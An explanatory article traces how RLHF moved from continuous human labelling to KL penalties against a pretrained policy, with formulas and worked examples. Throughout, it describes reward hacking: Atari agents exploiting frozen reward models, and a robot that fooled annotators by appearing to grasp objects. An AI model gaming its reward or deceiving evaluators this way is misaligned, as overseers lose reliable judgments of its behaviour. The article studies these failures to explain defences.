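# Why language-model RLHF moved from continuous reward updating to KL penalties against a pretrained policy

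## What are the two ways of training a model from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare two or more of the model's outputs, such as two clips of it playing a video game or two summaries of one article, and pick the one they prefer. A separate model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to deep neural networks in 2017, testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019, and in 2022 used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

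The model that predicts human preferences makes mistakes, and training against it can produce behaviour that exploits them. Developers have guarded against this in two main ways. One is to keep asking people about the newest behaviour throughout training and use their answers to correct the predictor. The other is to keep the predictor fixed, start from a model that already behaves sensibly, and subtract a penalty from its reward when training moves it away from that starting point. The game-playing systems of 2017 and 2018 relied on continual questioning, while language-model systems from 2020 onward relied mainly on the penalty. Developers can also use both.

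### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to every available action. The actions are joystick moves for an Atari player and tokens (words and word fragments) for a language model. After the policy acts, it receives a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. One complete attempt, such as writing a whole summary, is an *episode*.

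Sometimes a programmer can write down the reward, as with the score in a video game, but often nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A formula over the robot's sensors would capture the intention only roughly, so the robot could satisfy the formula without doing what people wanted. People can still recognise a properly scrambled egg, even if they could neither write the formula nor control the robot's arm themselves.

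Annotators cannot watch every attempt. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained each of their game-playing agents for 50 million steps and showed annotators clips 25 steps long. A full run cut into such clips would give about a million pairs. Contractors in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds per pair, so at four seconds each, one person would need about 1,100 hours to label one run of one game. The largest labelling schedule Ibarz and colleagues used had 6,800 comparisons, which would take under eight hours at the same pace.

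A *reward model* is a neural network that developers fit to a modest number of human comparisons and then use to score everything else the policy does. It stands in for the *true reward*, which is whatever the designers actually want. In a game, researchers can use the score to check the true reward, but for text they have to ask people again.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators compare outputs because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports this problem from early trials, and reports that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. But reinforcement learning needs a number, so "A is better than B" has to be converted into scores for A and B.

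The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of A. The model then assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that the person picks A. That chance rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. For a video clip, the score r(A) is the sum of the rewards at each step of the clip.

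Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training lowers the total loss over all comparisons. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B.

The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and developers have to choose where zero is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their reward model so that human-written summaries averaged 0. The formula also assumes that people almost never err when the gap is wide, but tired contractors sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, which lowers a predicted probability of 73%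 to about 71% and caps all predictions at 95%.

The later papers kept the principle but changed how they asked the question. Ziegler and colleagues had people choose the best of four texts, which puts four terms in the denominator. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people ranked four to nine answers at a time, because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs while the person reads the prompt only once.

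### How a reward model goes wrong

A reward model is reliable only on behaviour similar to what appeared in its training comparisons. Those comparisons come from the policies that existed when they were collected. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score behaviour unlike anything in them, a problem called *distribution shift*. For example, if annotators saw only honest summaries and tended to prefer the more detailed ones, the reward model will score detail highly but will have no data on invented detail.

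*Reward model exploitation* happens when the policy raises its reward-model score through behaviour that does not raise the true reward, or that lowers it. In the imagined case, the policy would pad its summaries with plausible fabrications. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so it amplifies the reward model's errors wherever they overrate a behaviour. Errors would do limited harm if the policy only ran into them at random. A run has reached *over-optimization* when the reward-model score keeps climbing while the true reward falls. Ibarz and colleagues use the wider term reward hacking, which also covers hand-written reward functions.

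### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and PPO

Christiano and colleagues started from a policy with random parameters, which moves the joystick at random, whereas a language-model policy has already been trained on text before it learns from human preferences. In *pretraining*, developers train a network to predict the next token in text. Stiennon and colleagues' models were trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The pretrained model writes fluently but isn't specialised for any task. *Supervised fine-tuning* then continues the same next-token training on examples of the wanted task, such as Reddit posts paired with the posters' own summaries, or instructions paired with answers by hired labellers.

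The next stage is reinforcement learning, and all three language-model papers use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of tokens in answers that score above the estimate and lowers it for answers that score below. It also limits how much one round of updates can gain from changing any token's probability. The policy then writes a new batch, and the process repeats.

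PPO's limit on policy changes is separate from the penalty for drifting from the pretrained policy. PPO compares the policy with its own version from one batch earlier, so small changes can add up to a large one over many batches. The summarization runs of Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million episodes in batches of 512, or nearly 4,000 batches.

### KL divergence

To penalise drift, developers need a measure of how far the policy has moved from the *reference policy*, the fixed pretrained or fine-tuned model that it should stay near. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained policy π and a reference policy ρ,

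KL(π, ρ) = the sum, over all possible outputs y, of π(y) × ln(π(y) / ρ(y))

At a point in a sentence where only two words are possible, the reference policy might give them probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the trained policy (0.9, 0.1). The first word contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.53 and the second 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.16, so the KL divergence is about 0.37 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two policies in this example changes the divergence to 0.51, because the order matters.

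The divergence adds up token by token over a whole text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, they aimed for a total of 10 nats over 24-token continuations. That averages about 0.42 nats per token, a little more than in the two-word example. The *KL penalty* subtracts the divergence, times a coefficient β, from the reward.

### Three meanings of "online", and two of "offline"

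Much confusion about this history comes from the word "online". It can mean that people label the current policy's behaviour during training, or that developers refit the reward model during training. Reinforcement-learning researchers also use it for a policy that learns from samples it has just produced rather than from a stored log of old behaviour.

These do not always occur together. PPO always trains on fresh samples, so a run against a reward model that nobody has updated for months is still "online" reinforcement learning, even though no human has seen the policy's new behaviour. In the system that Ibarz and colleagues built, people labelled new clips throughout and the reward model kept changing, but the policy learned partly from a store of past play that permanently included an expert's moves. Fresh labels and refitting usually go together, since there is little point in refitting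 on old data, and *continuous labelling* here means doing both.

"Offline" is more confusing, because papers from largely the same OpenAI group use it for different things. Ziegler and colleagues use it to mean that every comparison is between samples from the original language model, before any reinforcement learning, which is *one-round labelling*. They contrast it with online collection and propose a middle course called batched collection, in which researchers gather comparisons, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then gather more comparisons from the new policy and repeat.

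A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had moved "entirely to the offline setting", by which they meant this alternation of large labelling rounds and retraining. In 2019 this was called "batched", and *batched labelling* is the clearer name. The training data for the 2020 reward models include thousands of comparisons of output from policies trained with reinforcement learning, but a reader who took "offline" in its 2019 sense would conclude that they include none.

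### Five systems side by side

Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both finish training the reward model before they start training a policy on it, so the reward model stays fixed within a single run.

| System | Starting policy | When people labelled | Reward model frozen during policy training? | What held the policy back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Random | Throughout training, at a falling rate | No | Fresh labels; no reference policy |
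| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Imitation of an expert player | 500 labels first, then 6,300 during training (largest schedule) | No | Fresh labels, and a training term that favours the expert's moves on the recorded games |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Pretrained GPT-2 | Throughout training in the main summarization runs; one round in others | No in the main summarization runs, with 19 refits; yes in the one-round runs | Fresh labels and a KL penalty |
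| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Language model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | In large batches between training runs | Yes, within each run | KL penalty, with new labels between runs |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-3 fine-tuned on labellers' demonstrations | Mostly on supervised policies, with some labels on PPO policies | Yes, within each run | KL penalty |

The 2019 system in the table, OpenAI's first large language-model experiment, used a KL penalty while people were still labelling fresh output, so it did not trade one protection for the other. The labelling schedule changed a year later. The 2018 game-playing system started from human play and was still pulled toward it during training, so the systems don't divide neatly into game players that began from nothing and language models that began from human data.

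## Why did early deep RL from preferences keep collecting labels during training?

The agents that learned from human preferences in 2017 began by acting at random, and their behaviour changed almost completely during training. This caused severe distribution shift, so researchers kept collecting labels to counter it. They tested training without fresh labels in one experiment in 2017 and another in 2018.

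### The 2017 training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from that play and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that the two can't be compared. The system discards pairs of the last kind.
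3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons that people have made so far.

The policy produces clips of its behavior, annotators compare them, the reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward model. These steps run at the same time, so the reward changes while the policy is training on it. The team therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust action probabilities directly and had coped with changing rewards in earlier work. For the simulated robots, they also added a bonus for varied actions, because the algorithm used there can explore too little when the reward keeps changing.

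The clips lasted 1.7 seconds in the Atari games and 1.5 seconds on the robots. Annotators took a while to understand very short clips, while for longer ones the judging time grew in proportion to length. The team chose roughly the shortest length at which that proportion held. They told annotators to judge only what happened within the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there.

The team also blacked out the on-screen score and concealed the ends of episodes, since the agent could otherwise learn that falling is bad from runs that stop when the robot falls over. This left human feedback as the agent's only guide to what it should do.

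### Why early labels go stale

Each Atari run began with 500 comparisons of clips from a randomly initialized policy. The team trained the reward model for 200 passes over these labels before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk of the policy permanently learning bad behavior from an untrained reward model. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from a randomly initialized policy.

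As training continued, the policy changed, and so did the situations it reached. For example, an agent that improves at Space Invaders reaches the second level, which an annotator is unlikely to see in clips of random play. A policy's *occupancy distribution* is how often it visits each situation. In ordinary supervised learning the data stay fixed while the model trains, but here the reward model's output steers the policy towards new situations. As the policy improves, it therefore moves further from the clips used to train the reward model.

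Christiano and colleagues therefore collected labels throughout the run at a falling rate. In the Atari games, the rate after T steps was roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million), so it halved after 5 million steps and fell to one-eleventh of its initial value by the end of a 50-million-step run. Under this schedule, about 29% of the labels collected during training came in the first tenth of the run and 25% in the second half. The team described this as a balance between having a good reward model from the start and adapting it as the agent met new states.

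The Atari experiments also discarded old labels, training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones kept enough weight as the total grew. A run with 5,500 labels would have dropped all its comparisons of random play well before the end.

Uneven labelling may have hurt training somewhat even when labels kept coming. Human contractors worked at irregular rates, and the team suspected that this concentrated labels in narrow parts of the game. That could help explain why human labels often did slightly worse than the same number of simulated ones. The team attributed the Hopper robot's erratic progress to one contractor who didn't follow the usual schedule.

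### What happened when all the labels came first

The 2017 paper includes ablations, which remove one component of a system to see what it contributed. In one, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the beginning of training. The robot experiments used 700 labels and averaged five runs. The Atari experiments averaged three runs and used 5,500 labels, except for the version with early labels, which used 5,000.

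All these labels were synthetic. A program picked whichever clip had the higher true reward, so annotator error can't explain the results. The missing 500 labels can't explain them in at least one game, Pong, because agents there came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with only 3,300 labels spread over training.

Agents trained only on early labels performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Agents that received labels throughout training finished around 20 points ahead.

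According to "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a reward model trained only on early labels captured only part of the true reward, because the states the policy visited kept changing. In Pong, for example, a beginner misses the ball constantly and almost never wins a point, so comparisons of its play would mostly show that missing is worse than not missing, and little about winning a point. A policy that maximizes this partial reward would have good reason to return the ball but none to try for a winning shot.

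Christiano and colleagues concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically", but their experiment supports a narrower claim. It compared labels collected only at the start, when the agent could not yet play, with labels collected throughout training, so it did not separate the effect of timing from the effect of the agent's skill. They did not try a single round of labels on a competent policy, or a few large rounds with training in between, either of which might have done much better.

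### Starting from an expert's play

Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 system, started from human demonstrations instead of random behavior. They thought that comparing clips of the same aimless wandering would reveal little about the task. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. Six of the games had appeared in the 2017 experiments. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore, and an agent that presses buttons at random rarely scores.

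Training began with imitation of the expert. The imitating policy then played, an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from that play, and the team fitted the reward model to the answers. After a second round of training on the demonstrations, the main loop ran for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stayed fixed within an iteration. Between iterations, the annotator labelled new clips and the reward model trained on all the labels collected so far, since this system never discarded any. Real people labelled in small batches about every six hours, or once in 12 iterations.

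Whenever the algorithm sampled an old step from the replay buffer, it recomputed the reward with the current reward model, so correcting the reward model also changed what the policy learned from its earlier mistakes.

Demonstrations helped most in the games where exploration was hardest. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, however many labels they had. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. With about 1,000 labels, combining demonstrations and preferences outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

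Imitating the expert hurt performance in Enduro, a driving game that the expert played rather badly. Agents scored about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with them, while the expert averaged 641. When Ibarz and colleagues faded out the imitation term during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert's guidance late in the run. Two of the paper's conference reviewers questioned keeping the expert's moves in the replay buffer permanently, one of them because poor demonstrations would keep pulling the policy the wrong way.

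### Freezing a reward model that had already worked

The 2018 paper also tested whether a finished reward model could train an agent without further labels. For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on the full schedule of 6,800 labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent seemed to have an advantage, since it learned from a finished reward model from the start, while the original agent had learned from one that was still being trained.

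The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuous labelling in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward climbed steeply while its game score collapsed, which is over-optimization. The team saw similar episodes during continuous labelling, especially when they added errors to the labels, but those were temporary. They found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen.

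These results are harder to explain than the Pong volleys because the frozen reward model was trained on labels from every stage of a successful run, not just a beginner's play. But 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of that run, and they show only what one agent did. When the new agent behaved in ways the labelled clips didn't show, the reward model's scores were guesses, and 50 million steps of training gave the agent ample time to find behaviour that the model scored too highly.

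*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which reprints the graph of a frozen run, argues more generally that a reward model has to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, both to draw the agent towards good states and to keep it away from bad ones.

The reward model's errors were easier to exploit for two reasons. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips contain no points and are labeled ties, which give the model little information about what earns points. The reward model was also less accurate over 25 steps than over 1,000. Ibarz and colleagues blame this for exploitation in games where an agent can benefit from badly timed rewards. Suppose a game awards points when the character picks up a key, but the reward model spreads that reward over the frames just before. An agent could then collect the predicted reward repeatedly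 by hovering beside the key without taking it.

Continuous labelling lets annotators correct loopholes in the reward model as the policy exploits them. When the policy starts using a loophole more often, clips of that behaviour reach the annotator, who prefers other clips, and the next refit of the reward model lowers the behaviour's score. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that fool it.

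Collecting labels during training can correct an exploit only once it is common enough to appear in the sampled clips. By the end of a full-schedule run, the formula in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives about five new pairs, or ten clips, per 100,000 steps. An exploit that took up a tenth of the agent's play would appear in about one of those ten clips. An exploit that took up a hundredth would go unseen for about a million steps on average.

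### Did the frozen runs keep the demonstrations?

Ibarz and colleagues write only that they trained the new agent "from scratch", which could mean that it went through the usual pretraining or that it had no demonstrations at all. If the new agents did have the expert's demonstrations, the 2018 test is also evidence about a second protection, the pull towards human behaviour.

The scores support the first reading. Agents without demonstrations never made real progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, yet the paper describes the game scores in the frozen runs as plummeting, which requires them to have been well above zero. This isn't conclusive, because a finished reward model might have taught an agent without demonstrations to score some points before its score fell.

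Assuming that the demonstrations stayed, neither a pretrained start nor a permanent imitation term prevented exploitation. The imitation term may have failed because it applies only to the expert's recorded moves, about 18,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 11,000 in Private Eye. On those moves, it pushes the policy to rate the expert's action above the alternatives. In situations the expert never entered, it affects the policy only through what the network generalizes from the recordings, so an agent could agree with the expert everywhere the expert had been and still exploit the reward model elsewhere.

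### A good policy can come from a bad reward model

The frozen test took up half a page of the 2018 paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied it further in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from 2,000 synthetic comparisons, froze the reward model, and trained new agents on it from random starts. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model.

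McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling and kept the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. In an example run with 8 million training steps, the labelled clips overwhelmingly showed good running, while in one with 1 million steps they were spread over good and bad. The researchers hypothesize that the reward model in the longer run had fit skilled behaviour too closely to be useful for training a beginner. The effect did not appear when they repeated the comparison in a small grid world. In a different grid world, they saw directly that the reward model gave spuriously high scores to a part of the map that the original agent had seldom visited.

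With continuous labelling, the reward model needs to be right only about the current policy's behaviour, and only until the next refit, so a run can end with an excellent policy and a reward model that would mislead any other agent. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method at most learns a policy from preferences and shouldn't count as learning a reward function. The choice in 2017 to discard all but the newest 3,000 labels kept the reward model current for the agent in training. If the hypothesis is right, it would also have made the reward model worse for training a new agent, though nobody in these papers tested that.

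Researchers still label the newest behaviour in settings like these. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward function, such as average vehicle speed as a stand-in for good traffic flow, which an agent can exploit by blocking the motorway on-ramps. Their method trains a policy on the flawed reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a safe but mediocre policy, learns a correction, and repeats. On benchmarks designed to provoke exploitation, it matched or beat methods that learned a reward from preferences alone, with substantially fewer comparisons. The researchers distinguish their problem from that of language models, where developers have a strong reference policy and can penalise divergence from it.

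### What the labels could not correct

Most of the evidence for continuous labelling comes from synthetic labels, including the 2017 ablation and almost certainly the frozen test, since the human-labelled setup had only one run per game and so no best run to choose. The exploitation in 2018 therefore happened with labels that agreed with the game score, so the problem was that they didn't cover enough behaviour, not that they were wrong. But human labellers may fail to mark down an exploit that a program would always catch by looking up the score. One reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues worried that the simulated annotator was just helping the agent reconstruct the game's own reward.

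Human annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Annotators also tried to coach the agent through their labels. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they rewarded hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced these behaviours.

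OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The annotators approved of this even though they were watching the robot's current behaviour. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

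The test with a frozen reward model also used few runs. Ibarz and colleagues ran each of their synthetic setups three times, and their graphs of predicted reward against game score show a single run per game. Six of the nine games did not show the dramatic collapse, so a frozen reward model is dangerous in some tasks and adequate in others, but three runs per game give little evidence about which tasks are which. Ibarz and colleagues claim only that continuous feedback is effective against exploitation in Atari games.

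Some tasks, such as a robot's backflip, have no game score to check against, so the predicted reward can rise whether the agent is improving or exploiting errors in the reward model. On these tasks, new human comparisons are also the main way to tell which is happening.

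## What does a KL penalty do, and why does it need a pretrained policy?

The Atari agents of 2017 began with random play, so there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. A pretrained language model already writes fluent text, and training against a flawed reward can destroy that ability. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the pretrained one, so a change improves the training objective only if it raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty.

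### From control theory to melodies and chatbots

The penalty comes from *KL control*, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward but is penalised for deviating from a *prior policy*, a default way of acting. Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen, Konrad Rawlik and their co-authors published work on it between 2007 and 2012. The priors in the early learning algorithms contained little information about any task. One algorithm used the agent's own policy from the previous round, which slows changes to the policy much as PPO does. Another, from 2015, used a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability, to stop the agent overestimating the value of its actions.

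In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead used a trained generative model as the prior. They trained a small neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note and kept a frozen copy of it. They then trained a second copy by reinforcement learning to follow rules of music theory, such as staying in key, with a KL penalty for drifting from the frozen copy. The team regarded its handwritten rules as an incomplete measure of a good melody, so the network also had to retain what it had learned from real songs. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes were in excessively repeated runs. Reinforcement learning cut this to almost zero, and listeners rated the new melodies significantly more pleasing.

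The team also trained a network on the rules alone, without the prior. The frozen copy assigned this network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 38. The network had 38 actions to choose from, so judged by the songs, it was choosing at random.

Three years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots. The new chatbot had to learn from 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots, without trying out replies of its own. Its algorithm estimated the future reward of each possible next word, and such estimates tend to be too high for words that the data barely cover. The chatbot could not correct these errors by trying the words and observing the reward. A policy trained against a frozen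 reward model has much the same problem. The KL penalty kept the chatbot close to a pretrained dialogue model, and so to replies that the data were likely to cover.

The reward combined signs that people were enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment and laughter, with a bonus for asking questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question on every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote realistic sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Crowd workers rated each chatbot on five seven-point scales. Average totals were between 10.6 and 11.9 for three methods without the penalty, and between 14.0 and 14.7 for three with it. The penalised chatbots drew more positive reactions from people than the pretrained model did, but they did not beat it on quality. Jaques and colleagues blamed the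 reward, which left out much of what makes a conversation good.

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from these two papers and combined it with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In the *Regularization* chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular way to control over-optimization and says most implementations use it as of 2026.

### The penalised reward and the policy that maximises it

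For a prompt x and an output y, the policy trains on the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy in training and ρ the reference policy. Nobody can sum over all possible texts to get the exact KL divergence, so developers estimate it from samples. The policy writes a text, both models compute the probability of every token in it, and the program subtracts one total log-probability from the other. If the text has a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −32 under the reference, the deduction is 12β. If the reference policy gives the text the higher probability, the deduction is negative and becomes a bonus. Averaged over many texts from the policy, the deduction equals β times the KL divergence.

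Because the samples come from the policy, the penalty is large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. It is much smaller when the policy stops producing some of the reference policy's common outputs. For example, a policy that produced only the more likely half of the reference policy's outputs, by probability, and kept their relative probabilities would have a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

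A short derivation gives the policy with the highest average penalised reward. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = the sum, over all y, of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ρ(y))]

Define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

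J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, the reference policy with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

### When an exploit wins

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs. The reference policy produces the first 90% of the time, the second 9.9% and the third 0.1%. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 8, but the third is an exploit that people would reject.

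| Output | Reference probability | Reward-model score | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 2 | Optimal policy, β = 2, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 39.7% | 82.1% | 2.8% |
| Better | 9.9% | 2 | 11.9% | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 8 | 48.4% | 3.0% | 92.6% |

At β = 1, the exploit becomes the most common output, while at β = 2 it stays rare. The formula for π\* shows why. The optimal policy writes the exploit more often than some other output when

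(exploit's score − other output's score) / β > ln(other output's reference probability / exploit's reference probability)

The exploit is 900 times less likely than the ordinary output under the pretrained policy, and ln 900 is about 6.8. Its score is 7 higher, so at β = 1 it is slightly favored. At β = 2 its advantage is halved to 3.5, well below 6.8, so the ordinary output is favored.

The penalty therefore works best against exploits that the reference policy would almost never produce, such as strings of nonsense, and does little against exploits that the reference policy often produces. If one in ten of the reference policy's summaries already contained an invented detail, summaries without one would be only nine times as common, and at β = 1 a score advantage of 2.2 would be enough for most of the trained policy's summaries to contain one.

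Something similar happened in Jaques and colleagues' second experiment, in which a network wrote chemical formulas as strings of characters and earned reward for drug-like properties. The network could exploit the reward by writing a lone nitrogen atom repeatedly or long chains of carbon, so the team added penalties for strings that were too short or had too many carbons in a row. Even then, training with the prior produced simpler, more carbon-heavy molecules, and their average score on a broader measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The team attributed this partly to the high rewards that simple molecules earn and partly to carbon already being very likely under the pretrained network, which meant the prior did little to discourage these molecules.

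### Why a random agent would gain almost nothing

The table's last column uses the same scores and β as the column before it, but gives all three outputs equal prior probability. The exploit is no longer rarer than the other outputs, so any advantage in score makes it the most likely one, and the optimal policy picks it about 93% of the time.

A randomly initialised Atari agent is close to this case, because it presses every button about equally often. For a uniform prior over N actions, the KL divergence is

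KL(π, uniform) = ln N − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its actions are. Since ln N is a constant, subtracting the penalty amounts to adding β times the entropy to the reward, which is an *entropy bonus*, like the one Christiano and colleagues gave their simulated robots. It encourages varied behaviour but contains no information about which behaviour is sensible. Likewise, a uniform prior over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a line from a novel the same probability as random tokens of equal length.

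Ibarz and colleagues had a policy that imitated a human expert, which could in principle have served as the reference. But it had learned from a handful of recorded episodes, so its probabilities would probably have meant little in situations the expert never reached. The penalty depends on the reference policy giving sensible probabilities to whatever the trained policy does, including things nobody demonstrated. A language model pretrained on billions of tokens of varied text comes much closer to doing this.

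Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so training still started from a pretrained model but no longer used a reference policy. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate (the size of each training step) known to work well with a KL penalty, all three models quickly over-optimized. Smaller steps stabilised the smallest and largest models, but at 2.8 billion parameters none of the six entropy bonus strengths they tried beat the starting model. For the smallest model, small steps worked about as well without the entropy bonus.

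Their explanation is that the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back towards the reference, while an entropy bonus rewards the policy for making its own outputs less likely and doesn't pull it back. They ran each setting only once and used another language model, not people, to judge the summaries. Still, the failures were large and, at 2.8 billion parameters, consistent. Starting from a pretrained policy gave these models little protection without a penalty for moving away from it.

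### Three purposes and a controller

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for including the penalty. It serves as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and in their story-writing tasks it forms part of the task itself. The first two become clearer if the penalised reward is written as

R = r + β ln ρ − β ln π

The middle term rewards the policy for outputs to which the reference policy assigns high probability. The last term is the entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from concentrating its probability on a few outputs.

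The middle term is most directly related to exploitation. When all the comparisons come from the reference policy's outputs, texts that are rare under the reference policy are also rare in the reward model's training data. The team's smaller story-writing runs used 5,000 comparisons of four texts each, or 20,000 texts. A kind of text that the reference policy produces once in a thousand tries would appear about 20 times, while one it produces once in a million would probably not appear at all. The penalty is therefore largest where the reward model has the least training data. This is less true when people also label the trained policy's outputs, since the reward model is then trained on texts that the reference policy would seldom produce.

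The third purpose was to keep story continuations coherent and on topic. The team asked people to choose the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation. Because the penalty handled coherence and relevance, the reward model only had to capture style.

Choosing β was awkward because training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore set a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each step:

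error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The KL target was 10 nats for cheerful stories and 6 nats for descriptive ones. If the target is 10 nats and the policy's KL has drifted to 12, the error is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 steps.

A fixed β penalizes divergence, so a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas a target limits the divergence itself. In the three-output example at β = 2, raising the exploit's score from 8 to 80 would make the optimal policy choose it almost every time. With the score at 8, the optimal policy had a divergence of only 0.09 nats, and a limit at that level would keep the exploit below 4% however high its score. But the limit has to be tight relative to how rare the exploit is. Always writing an output with a reference probability of one in a thousand gives a divergence of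 only 6.9 nats. A 10-nat limit would let a policy write nothing but texts from a set that the reference policy produces about once in 22,000 tries.

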